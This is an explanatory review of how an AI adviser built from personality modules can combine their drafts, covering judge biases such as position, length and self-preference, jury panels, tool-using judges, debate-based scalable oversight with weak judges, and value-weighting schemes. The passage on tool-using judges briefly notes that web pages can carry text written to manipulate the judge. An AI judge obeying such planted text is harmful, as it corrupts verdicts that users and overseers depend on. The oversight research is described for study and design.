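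There is no good reason to expect these numbers to carry over to personality modules. Sakai and colleagues used copies of one model without assigned personalities, and their method gives more weight to answers whose reasoning is similar. The Candour module is meant to reason differently from the others, so its answers would probably get little weight.

### Cost, and questions without a right answer

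When three modules have each written one draft, the methods need the following extra work. The panel figure assumes that three judges each compare every pair once, and the rubric figure assumes ten judges, as in Sprejer and colleagues.

| Method | Extra model calls | Usable on free-text advice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on verdicts | 0 | Only if each draft includes a fixed verdict |
| Modules vote for a draft | 3 | Yes |
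| One judge selects | 1 | Yes |
| Three judges compare pairs | 9 | Yes |
| Ten rubric judges score | 30 | Yes |
| One judge synthesises | 1 | Yes |
| Delegation in groups of eight | 21 more drafts, plus the comparison of reasoning | Only if each draft includes a fixed verdict |

A selecting judge reads every draft but writes only a label, so the system can show the chosen draft at once. A synthesizing judge must write a whole answer after the last draft arrives, and each further layer of a Mixture-of-Agents adds to the wait before the first word.

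There is some evidence that a judge works better than a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which a judge did better than a majority vote when a debate ended without agreement, but it adds that a single flawed judge then determines the outcome. On the open-ended tasks of Maryanskyy and colleagues, letting the modules vote for a draft was no better than asking Opus once. However, the panel judges who compared the selected drafts with Opus's answer barely agreed with one another beyond chance. On such questions a judge's choice is partly a matter of taste, and a different judge would often choose differently.

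A system can combine selection and synthesis. LLM-Blender, a 2023 system that Maryanskyy and colleagues cite, first ranks the drafts with a trained scoring model and then merges only the best ones. In the café example, the judge could keep Caution's draft as the base and add only the new points from the other two.

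## How reliable the judge's verdict is

Selection, scoring and synthesis all depend on the judge preferring drafts for their content, but model judges also respond to other things, such as how familiar the wording is. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It also reports that judges tended to favour drafts that were longer, that appeared in a particular position, or that the judge's own model had written.

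Most measurements of these biases come from judges that grade chatbots for benchmarks. A judge that arbitrates between personality modules does nearly the same job, but the drafts it compares differ more in tone, so each bias may be larger or smaller than measured.

### Agreement with people and with known answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One benchmark, MT-Bench, tests whether a judge can predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Another, JudgeBench, tests whether it can identify the objectively correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's preferences 84.9% of the time and identified the correct answer 96.4% of the time. The figures for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini were 80.9% and 67.6%. Judges have become much better at identifying correct answers but only slightly better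 at matching people's preferences, which is closer to what a judge of advice has to do.

Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Gemini's kappa on people's preferences was only 0.51, and correcting for chance agreement explains only part of the drop from 84.9%. If "first", "second" and "tie" are equally common, 84.9% agreement gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. The 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the judges probably often name a winner where people see none. This could easily happen with two sensible drafts about the café.

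### One pair of drafts in both orders

A swap test shows the judge the same two drafts twice, in opposite orders. Suppose the judge has to choose between Candour's and Care's drafts. If it chooses Candour's both times, something in the draft decided the matter. If it chooses whichever draft came first, the verdict contains no information about the drafts. A designer might run the test on 100 requests and get these invented results:

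| Result over the two orders | Requests |
|---|---|
| Candour's draft wins both times | 40 |
| Care's draft wins both times | 20 |
| The first draft wins both times | 30 |
| The second draft wins both times | 10 |

The flip rate is the share of requests on which the winner changes with the order, here 40%. Position bias is how far the first draft's share of all verdicts is from 50%. The first draft wins 70 times when it is Candour's and 50 times when it is Care's. That is 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%, so the bias is 10 percentage points. Candour would win 70 of 100 requests in a program that always listed it first, but only 50 in one that always listed Care first.

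Position bias can be low even when the flip rate is high. If the judge had chosen the draft shown first in both orderings on 20 requests, and the draft shown second in both orderings on another 20, the position bias would be zero, but the order would still decide 40% of requests.

Norman and colleagues measured position biases ranging from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. The median flip rate was about 9% on people's preferences and 17% on questions with correct answers. Smaller judges can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that verdicts were inconsistent 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

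Asking the judge again in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in Norman's test, but its repeated verdicts were almost perfectly stable, with a reliability of 0.992.

A judge that shows little position bias on one task may also show much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points in Norman's test. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a swap test on a collection of summaries, and the order affected Haiku's verdict in 908 cases. In 794 of them Haiku chose whichever text came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), which studies models that sort items into ordered categories, reports that no correction it tried eliminated position bias, and that settings that worked well in one case often didn't in another. A designer therefore has to run the swap test on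 the judge the system will use, with the same prompt and the kind of drafts it will compare.

The judge's explanation can't replace the test either. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw, shown in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation of that choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, yet it preferred the flawed design when the order was reversed.

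Some flips are just random variation. Suppose the order of the drafts has no effect and the judge picks Candour's draft with probability q on each run. Its verdicts on two runs then differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.4% of verdicts reversed across four families of open models, and 78.8% for Google's Gemma 2, rates too high for this kind of random variation to explain.

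The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judge calls and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any real but weak preference in the tied pairs. A persona system can use the ties, for example by merging the two drafts. With three drafts, three rotations of the list put each draft in each position once.

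### Length and presentation

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers. The correlation was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges, far below the effects earlier researchers had reported. They warn that they used only one judging prompt.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge that tends to prefer them isn't necessarily biased. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge prefers the longer answer and subtracts how often people do. If a judge chose the longer draft in 65% of comparisons and people in 58%, its length bias would be 7 points. Among personality modules, Candour will usually write less than Care, so even a small bias towards length would consistently work against Candour. A simple precaution is to give all the modules the same word limit.

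*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) showed judges two identical plain texts in both orders, and they always declared a tie. But when one of two texts included something that looked like a citation, the order affected the verdict. A judge that shows no order bias on plain drafts may therefore show it once one module adds references.

### Preference for familiar text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave early evidence that models can recognise their own writing and prefer it. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better than the alternatives.

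Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of ten. Answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each model then judged its own answer against equal ones in both orders. With ρ for the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, and ρ₀ for the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own, the bias is

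β = ρ − ρ₀.

For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large Chinese model, this difference was 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was −0.229 (0.193 − 0.422), so Claude tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Of the twenty models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no significant preference.

A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but its verdicts nearly always changed with the order of the answers, so it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time and the designated answer just as rarely. The measure also can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for the style it happens to write in. This distinction hardly matters for a persona system, since the same module would win either way.

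Awuni and colleagues studied judges that share a model family with one of the writers, such as a large Qwen model judging answers from the Qwen family. No judge read its own answers. The researchers compared the support each family's answers received from the judge in that family with the support the same answers received from the other judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families was 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but this measure is affected by answer quality, and Qwen's answers were better and Yi's worse.

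Newer models show similar effects, though not everywhere:

- Compared with human labels and with six unrelated judges, GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers by 5.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 7.6 points, according to *PRIMEAPE*.
- *GAUGE* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges. Opus scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and this gap was 0.75 points wider on a seven-point scale than the gap for other agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed.
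- In tests of child safety, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family, as *CAREBench* (2026) reports.
- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used tasks that a program can also grade. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by just 0.012 on average, about the same as other models' work, although it overrated itself by 0.172 on one of the measures.

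The last result suggests that a judge shows less favouritism when it can check answers against a standard, but it comes from a single judge. Advice has no such standard. If Candour and the judge both run on Claude and Care runs on GPT, Candour may win a few extra close contests because it shares the judge's model family. A judge from a third family would avoid this particular advantage.

Running every module on the judge's own model removes differences between model families, but familiarity could still affect the verdict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per word fragment to text from their own family. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect of family on the verdicts shrank by 61%. Care's gentle draft is probably closer than Candour's to what a commercial model writes without a persona, so it may be more familiar to the judge. None of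 these experiments used personality prompts to test this.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of the five categories won overall. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% among strongly biased models. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat with a bias of about 21 points.

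### Agreeing too easily

A judge may also accept whatever it reads. In *JUDGEBOARD*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked open models to decide whether GPT-4o-mini's answers to competition mathematics problems were right, and half of them were wrong. In algebra, Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 5.4% of the wrong answers, but its overall accuracy was still 52.1% because it accepted nearly every answer. Qwen3 30B, the best model in the test, recognised 57.0% of wrong answers in algebra and 82.5% in number theory. Large models weren't always good judges, since the older Mixtral 8x22B recognised less than 10% of wrong answers in both subjects.

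A judge like this has little basis for rejecting a fluent but mistaken draft, so confidence and style are more likely to decide the winner. A designer can test for this by having a model rewrite Care's draft in Candour's voice, and the reverse, without changing any claim or recommendation. If the winning content changes after the swap, the judge is responding to the voice. The rewritten drafts need checking, because a forceful rewrite can turn "might lose money" into "will lose money". If the judge fails the test, the program could convert every draft to a neutral list of claims and recommendations before the judge reads it, though this would also hide tone from a judge that is supposed to assess it.

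Deference to the majority needs a different test, in which the judge reads the same three drafts twice, once with a note that two modules agree and once without it. If the judge chooses the majority's draft only when it sees the note, the modules' agreement has influenced its verdict. Some influence is reasonable if the modules agreed independently. Bertalanič and Fortuna's modules often followed the majority in debate, but none of these experiments tested whether a separate judge does the same.

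### Panels of judges

Combining the verdicts of judges with different biases may partly cancel those biases out. Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, cost less than a seventh as much, and favoured its own members' text less.

A panel of judges can't remove a bias that all its members share, and correlated errors limit its benefits as they do for modules. The result also depends on which judges are on the panel. In Awuni's experiment, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight. On comparisons where two human readers agreed, the panel matched them only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always choosing the most common verdict.

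Bi and colleagues gave several copies of a small model different styles of reasoning, let them debate whether an answer was right, and then took a vote. They report that a panel built on Qwen3 14B was on average 2 points more accurate than the best large model on the competition mathematics problems. By itself, Qwen3 14B recognised only 34.4% of the wrong algebra answers. This is encouraging for judges built from small models, but the test again used questions with known answers.

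### A courtroom of advocates and jurors

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, split judging into three roles. In the faster version, the system compares two answers as follows:

1. Three advocates for each answer write short defences of it, and a model merges them into one case per answer.
2. A judge scores both cases on six criteria, such as accuracy, depth and how well they meet the other side's points.
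3. Five jurors read the whole transcript, without learning which model produced what, and vote. Their personas include a retired ethics professor, a social worker and a business owner.
4. If the jurors tie, the judge's scores decide.

In the slower version, each answer has an advocate that argues over several rounds, revising its case after reading the opponent's argument and the judge's comments. The debate stops when the scores settle or the token budget runs out. Of 1,200 debates, 58% ended by the second round, and forcing debates to continue changed only 6% of verdicts.

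With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the faster version agreed with people on 85.1% of MT-Bench comparisons and the slower version on 86.3%, while a single judge scored 72.5%. The faster version used about 3,050 tokens per comparison, the slower one 4,650 and the single judge 850. The researchers also varied the jury:

| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
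| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from having five votes. The table doesn't show that the advocates helped, because a single juror without a persona got exactly the same score as an ordinary judge without a debate. Either the arguments made no difference, or the single-juror row is just the ordinary judge, in which case the experiment doesn't isolate the advocates' effect.

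The choice of personas hardly mattered. In another test, randomly chosen sets of five personas averaged 85.9% and the researchers' own set scored 86.1%, while jurors without personas scored 82.7%. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that personas help most on subjective tasks, where they raised agreement from 75.2% to 80.9%. On objective tasks, agreement rose by half a point to 80.6%. If their conclusion holds, systems like the café adviser would benefit from personas.

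The reported figures are inconsistent. Scores of 80.9% and 80.6% on two groups of tasks can't average to 85.1% overall. The jurors agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. If each vote names one of two answers, that much agreement means a five-juror majority can score at most about 7 points higher than its average member, but the reported gain from one juror with a persona to five is 10.3 points.

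The courtroom's advantage was also much smaller when Llama 3 70B was the judge. On 100 questions, the courtroom scored 73.9%, compared with 68.3% for an ordinary judge and 73.1% for ChatEval's simpler debate among judges. The vote among several judges is probably the safest part of the design to copy, since it gave the largest gain and needs no advocates.

### Judges that check claims

Some errors remain no matter how many judges read the drafts, because the drafts don't contain the evidence needed to catch them. A judge can recompute the figures behind Candour's claim that the café loses money at half-full tables. But to check Caution's claim that market stalls need no licence in the user's town, the judge has to look up the local rules.

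You et al.'s survey describes judges that take such steps before deciding. The judge chooses and runs a check, adds the result to its evidence, then continues or gives its verdict. Checks include searching the web, running code and having another model examine a single claim. The survey compares several of these systems with judges trained to reason without tools. All the judges in the table below run on models of seven or eight billion parameters, and the last row gives the best score on each test among the judges without tools.

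| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, trained to run code | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| VerifiAgent, checks steps with tools | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Best judge without tools | 86.0% | 73.9% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge was clearly ahead on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style. It was slightly behind the best judge without tools on JudgeBench, and VerifiAgent was far behind on all three benchmarks. The systems differ in training as well as in tools, so we can't tell from the table how much the tools alone contribute. The benchmarks also ask the judge to compare two finished answers, mostly without needing to look anything up, so they may underestimate what a tool-using judge can do with a real café plan.

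You et al. warn that a judge that uses tools may check the wrong claim, retrieve poor evidence or misread a result, and then present a verdict that looks well supported. Web pages can also contain text written to manipulate the judge. Each check makes the user wait longer. A program could check only factual claims on which the drafts disagree, or only claims that would change the recommendation.

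### A weaker judge and stronger debaters

AI safety researchers have studied a related problem, in which the judge knows less than the models it judges. They hope that two strong models arguing against each other will expose enough errors for a weaker judge to find the truth.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested how often a judge picks the right answer after hearing a debate. Two models defended different answers to a question about a story. They could read and quote the story, but the judge could not read it. After the debates, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

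Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. The judge was more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser argue for an answer, right or wrong, that had been assigned at random. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, the judge was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On tasks without this information gap, such as mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with answering alone.

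The information gap matters because it lets the debaters tell the judge things it doesn't know. A judge that can't see the story learns from every accurate quotation, and if one debater quotes it misleadingly, the other can respond by quoting the next sentence. If the judge already has all the information, the debaters can only offer reasoning it might have produced itself and some bad arguments it has to reject.

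When one answer is correct, the debater defending it can point to facts that support it, while the other has to hide or distort them. Persuasive skill then helps the honest debater more, at least in Khan's results. If neither answer is correct, neither debater has this advantage, and making both more persuasive just makes the outcome depend more on rhetoric.

The café request raises questions of both fact and value. The factual question is whether the plan would survive with the tables half full. A module that has worked through the spreadsheet may know something the judge doesn't, so a short debate with quoted figures could help. The value questions include whether the reply should be blunt or gentle, and how much a family's security should count against a lifelong ambition. No evidence hidden from the judge would settle these. If Candour and Care argue about them, the judge may simply pick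 the better advocate, or the one whose style it prefers. The designer can let the judge settle the figures, but has to decide separately how much each value should count, or ask the user.

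## How to weight modules that stand for different values

A designer who doesn't want the judge to settle conflicts of value by taste can give each value module a number for how much its opinion should count. This number is the module's nominal weight. In the simplest arrangement, every module scores every candidate reply, and a short program picks the reply with the highest weighted sum. If wᵢ is the weight of module i and sᵢ(a) is the score it gives reply a, the sum is

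S(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a),

and the weights add up to 1. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) describes a version with a second set of weights for the criteria, so a module's influence on any one criterion is the product of two weights.

### One set of scores and two winners

Suppose the system has three candidate replies to the café request. The blunt one says the café will lose money and the user shouldn't open it. The softened one raises the problem gently and suggests the market stall. The third gives no verdict and recommends an accountant. The modules have the weights and (invented) scores below.

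| Module | Weight | Blunt | Softened | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Care | 0.35 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Caution | 0.25 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The blunt reply gets 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.6 and wins. But a program could reasonably combine the same scores and weights in other ways. It can first rescale each module's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It can use a Borda count, which ignores the size of the scores and gives each module's top-ranked reply 2 points, its second 1 and its last 0. Or it can count only each module's top-ranked reply.

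| Rule | Blunt | Softened | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw scores | **7.60** | 6.15 | 4.45 |
| Weighted sum of rescaled scores | 0.40 | **0.635** | 0.425 |
| Weighted Borda count | 0.80 | **1.35** | 0.85 |
| Weighted first choices | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The raw scores favour the blunt reply because Candour's scores span the whole scale, while Care's and Caution's each stay within two points. Multiplying each module's range by its weight gives 4.0 for Candour, 0.7 for Care and 0.5 for Caution. By this rough measure, Candour's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on final answers, is 77%, nearly twice its nominal 40%. On raw scores, the blunt reply would keep winning until Candour's nominal weight fell below about 0.21, with the other two modules sharing the rest in the same proportions as before. On rescaled scores, Candour would need a nominal weight of about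 0.57 for the blunt reply to win.

When the modules vote yes or no, their weights can also be a poor guide to their power. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, any two modules outvote the third, so all three have equal power. Raising Candour's weight to 0.49 doesn't change this, but raising it to 0.51 lets Candour decide every vote alone.

### Scores without a common unit

Whether Candour's 77% is justified depends on what its scores mean. Its scores may be extreme because honesty matters a great deal in this case, or just because its prompt describes a forceful character, and the scores alone don't show which. Adding two points to all of Candour's scores wouldn't change the result, since every reply's total would rise equally, but widening the gaps between them would.

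Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of eating pork. One theory forbids it absolutely, and another weighs the pleasure of the meal against the harm to the pig. No way of expressing both judgements in one unit is widely accepted, and philosophers dispute whether one is possible even in principle. With language models, the choice of scale adds a technical problem. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), researchers rarely vary the design of the numerical scale in experiments.

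Rescaling gives every module the same range, but it makes the result depend on which replies are on the list. Suppose the judge adds a fourth reply that insults the user. Care and Caution score it 0, and Candour scores it 5. Care's scores now run from 0 to 8, so its 6 for the blunt reply rescales to 0.75 instead of 0. Caution's score for the blunt reply changes in the same way. The blunt reply now beats the softened one by 0.85 to 0.73, although no module favours the insult and the original scores for the other three replies haven't changed. A designer can avoid this by working out each module's typical range from a fixed collection of replies to many requests, but someone still has to choose a representative collection.

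Adding a module similar to an existing one also gives more weight to the value they share. Suppose the designer adds a module called Frankness, which scores replies exactly as Candour does and also has a weight of 0.40. On the original three replies, the rescaled totals become 0.800 for blunt and 0.795 for softened, so the blunt reply wins. To prevent this, a designer can give each value one weight and split it among the modules that stand for that value. The designer must then decide when two modules stand for the same value, which may not be obvious for modules called Honesty and Transparency.

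If the judge instead always follows the module with the largest weight, splitting a value into several modules weakens that value. Newberry and Ord describe someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right but divides that confidence equally among ten variants. If this person follows the single theory they find most likely, they will act on egoism, which they give 10%, because each variant of utilitarianism gets only 9%. The judge would make the same mistake if the designer split Candour's 0.40 evenly between two modules, because Care's 0.35 would then be the largest weight.

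### Vetoes

Some designers want certain failures to rule out a reply, however well it does otherwise. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, combines weighted scores in several areas, but a system that triggers any "autofail" condition fails regardless of its total. A value module could have a similar veto. For example, a caution module might block any reply that tells a user in crisis to handle it alone.

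A veto based on scores has the same scale problem as a weighted sum. If each module may block replies it scores below 5, Candour blocks the softened reply and the refusal to give a verdict, leaving only the blunt reply. If the limit is 7, Care and Caution also block the blunt reply, and none are left. A system with vetoes therefore needs a fallback reply. Written conditions are probably safer than score limits, because a person can check whether a reply meets them without knowing whether a module tends to score high or low.

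### Expected choiceworthiness

The weighted sum has a counterpart in the philosophy of moral uncertainty, the study of what someone should do when they don't know which moral theory is right. "Maximise expected choiceworthiness" is the rule of multiplying each theory's score for an action by the probability that the theory is right, adding up the results and picking the action with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

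The formula is the same as the judge's, but here a weight expresses how important a value is. Giving Candour a weight of 40% describes its importance, not the probability that it is the one true value. A person can choose how important something is without being wrong about any fact. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) connects the philosophical rule with voting by treating each theory as a voter whose weight is its probability.

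The best-known objection to the rule is fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny probability can dominate the decision because it assigns enormous stakes. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. A theory with a weight of 0.01 that scores an action at −1,000 lowers the action's total by 10 points, enough to cancel a perfect score on a ten-point scale. If every module must score between 0 and 10, one with a weight of 0.01 can change a total by at most 0.1. This cap prevents fanaticism, but it also prevents a module's score from reflecting enormous stakes when they are real.

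In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a small system on this rule. They fine-tuned three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a text classifier, on examples of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. Their method uses a form of Borda count for theories that only rank actions, then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation so that none gains influence by using a wider scale. They weighted the three theories equally because a survey had found roughly equal support for them among philosophers. Dividing the café scores in the same way also makes the softened reply win, with 5.96 against 5.45 for declining and 5.38 for the blunt reply.

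The combined system agreed with ordinary moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. But any reasonable way of combining three partly independent models might have produced a similar gain, and the researchers didn't compare different weights or include real dilemmas. Three doctoral students in philosophy judged 14 of 16 combined verdicts to be right. All three thought the system would be of no use to an expert because it gave no reasons, which modules that write drafts can at least provide.

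### A parliament of modules

Newberry and Ord propose replacing the sum with an imaginary parliament. Bostrom (2009) had sketched the idea and called it "a kind of metaphor". Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before voting. No one has to compare Candour's points with Care's, because a module's power depends only on its number of delegates.

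Newberry and Ord suggest a voting method in which a reply with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. A majority then has a reason to bargain with small groups, since every vote for a reply it dislikes makes that reply more likely. To avoid absurd results from the lottery, they have the delegates negotiate as if it will decide, but then choose the reply with the most votes. Human politicians would soon notice this, but modules that remember nothing between requests might not. The designer would still have to mislead the modules in their prompts.

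The café scores show how the bargaining could work. If each module votes for its favourite, Candour's expected score from the lottery, on its own scale, is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 5.4. Care's is 6.95 and Caution's is 6.85. Candour scores the softened reply only 4, so it has no reason to accept it. But suppose a module proposes a fourth reply, which states the expected loss plainly and then suggests the market stall. If the modules score it 7, 7.5 and 7.5, each does better than with the lottery, so they can all vote for it. Choosing by the weighted sum of raw scores would rule out this compromise, by 7.3 to 7.6.

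Newberry and Ord think a weighted sum is generally poor at finding compromises. Suppose two theories score one option 10 and 1, another 1 and 10, and a compromise 5 and 5. No weights make the compromise win, since one of the other two options always totals at least 5.5. If the compromise scores 6 and 6, it wins only when the first theory's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Majority votes in the parliament can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A series of separate votes can also produce a result that every module scores below an available alternative. Suppose Candour gives 5 points to including the arithmetic in the reply, Care gives 5 to the question about dependants and Caution gives 5 to the market stall, and each gives −1 to each of the other two items. If the modules vote on one item at a time, each item loses by two votes to one and the reply ends up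 empty, which scores 0. The full reply would have scored 3 with every module. Voting on whole replies solves this case, but the same problem can arise across the many replies of a long conversation. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that bundling all of one's decisions into a single vote would remove the problem but be hopelessly complicated.

They also leave much of the procedure open, including who proposes the options, and concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses formal bargaining theory instead. A standard rule in that theory, the Nash bargaining solution, multiplies the parties' gains over a fallback outcome and picks the option with the largest product. Stretching one module's scale multiplies every reply's product by the same amount, so it can't change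 which reply wins, although the choice of fallback can.

### IBM's trained aggregator

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, describe a system from IBM that has value modules, a user profile and a judge. It has five modules, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each value, the researchers trained a classifier that estimates the probability that a text respects it. They then fine-tuned a copy of Open Assistant 12B, an open chat model, to write answers that the classifier scored highly. On 5,000 new questions, the classifiers gave these average scores:

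| Value | Original model | Module for that value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |

The training clearly worked, as measured by the classifiers. But the same classifiers had supplied the training signal, so the modules may partly have learned to produce whatever the classifiers score highly.

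A user's profile is a list of numbers showing how strongly the person holds each value. The paper's stated aim is to maximise the sum of the classifiers' scores, weighted by this profile. In practice, the researchers instead trained the judge, which they call a contextual aggregator, to reproduce reference answers from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of question-and-answer pairs with moral annotations. In each of about 91,000 training examples, the judge read a question, a profile and the five modules' drafts.

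Dognin and colleagues compared the trained aggregator with four baselines: the original model, two Llama 2 models given instructions and sample answers but no modules, and a Llama 2 13B model prompted to merge the five drafts. The trained aggregator scored best, and the prompted aggregator scored worst, below Llama 2 13B without modules.

The measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a reply shares with a reference answer. A reply that respects a user's values in different words can therefore score lower than one that only copies the corpus's phrasing. The trained aggregator had learned from that corpus, and the Llama models without modules had seen sample answers from it. The prompted aggregator had seen the modules' drafts instead. The ranking could therefore mostly reflect how much of the corpus's style each system had seen.

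The researchers do not report what happens when the profile changes. They could easily have kept a question and its drafts fixed, raised the weight on loyalty from 0.1 to 0.9, and checked whether the loyalty classifier scored the reply higher. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the profile works as a set of weights or the aggregator mostly ignores it.

### How a stubborn module gains weight

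Debate can also change the balance between modules, even when the designer treats them equally. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) took the 1,000 dilemmas on which commenters disagreed most from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate these in pairs for up to four rounds, choosing among five verdicts such as "the writer is at fault" and "nobody is at fault". They told the models in the prompt to change their verdict if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

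When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its opening verdict in only 3.1% of the dilemmas it debated with Claude and 0.6% of those it debated with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. In 290 dilemmas, GPT and Gemini began with different verdicts and later agreed. GPT changed its verdict in only six of its debates with Gemini, so at least 284 of those agreements were on GPT's original verdict. The same calculation for GPT and Claude gives at least 214 of 245. Although the models had equal nominal weights, their effective weights on these dilemmas were roughly 98 to 2 for GPT and Gemini and 87 to 13 for GPT and Claude.

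This affected the verdicts. GPT initially cleared the writer of blame in about 80% of cases, Claude in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%, so the debates moved towards GPT's more lenient view. Claude and Gemini also often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal freedom when they changed their verdicts.

GPT was much more likely to side with the other models when they spoke in turn. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement within one round, compared with about 40% in the opposite order. In a statistical model of all the debates, each vote already cast for a verdict in the current round multiplied by 9.2 the odds that GPT would choose that verdict. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. The module with the most influence in one format can therefore have much less in another.

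Changing the prompts helped only partly. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often, but GPT still did so least, and the models reached agreement no more often. Telling them to emphasise empathy made them mention it 20% to 40% more but hardly changed the course of the debates, so a module that talks more about its value doesn't necessarily have more influence on the verdict.

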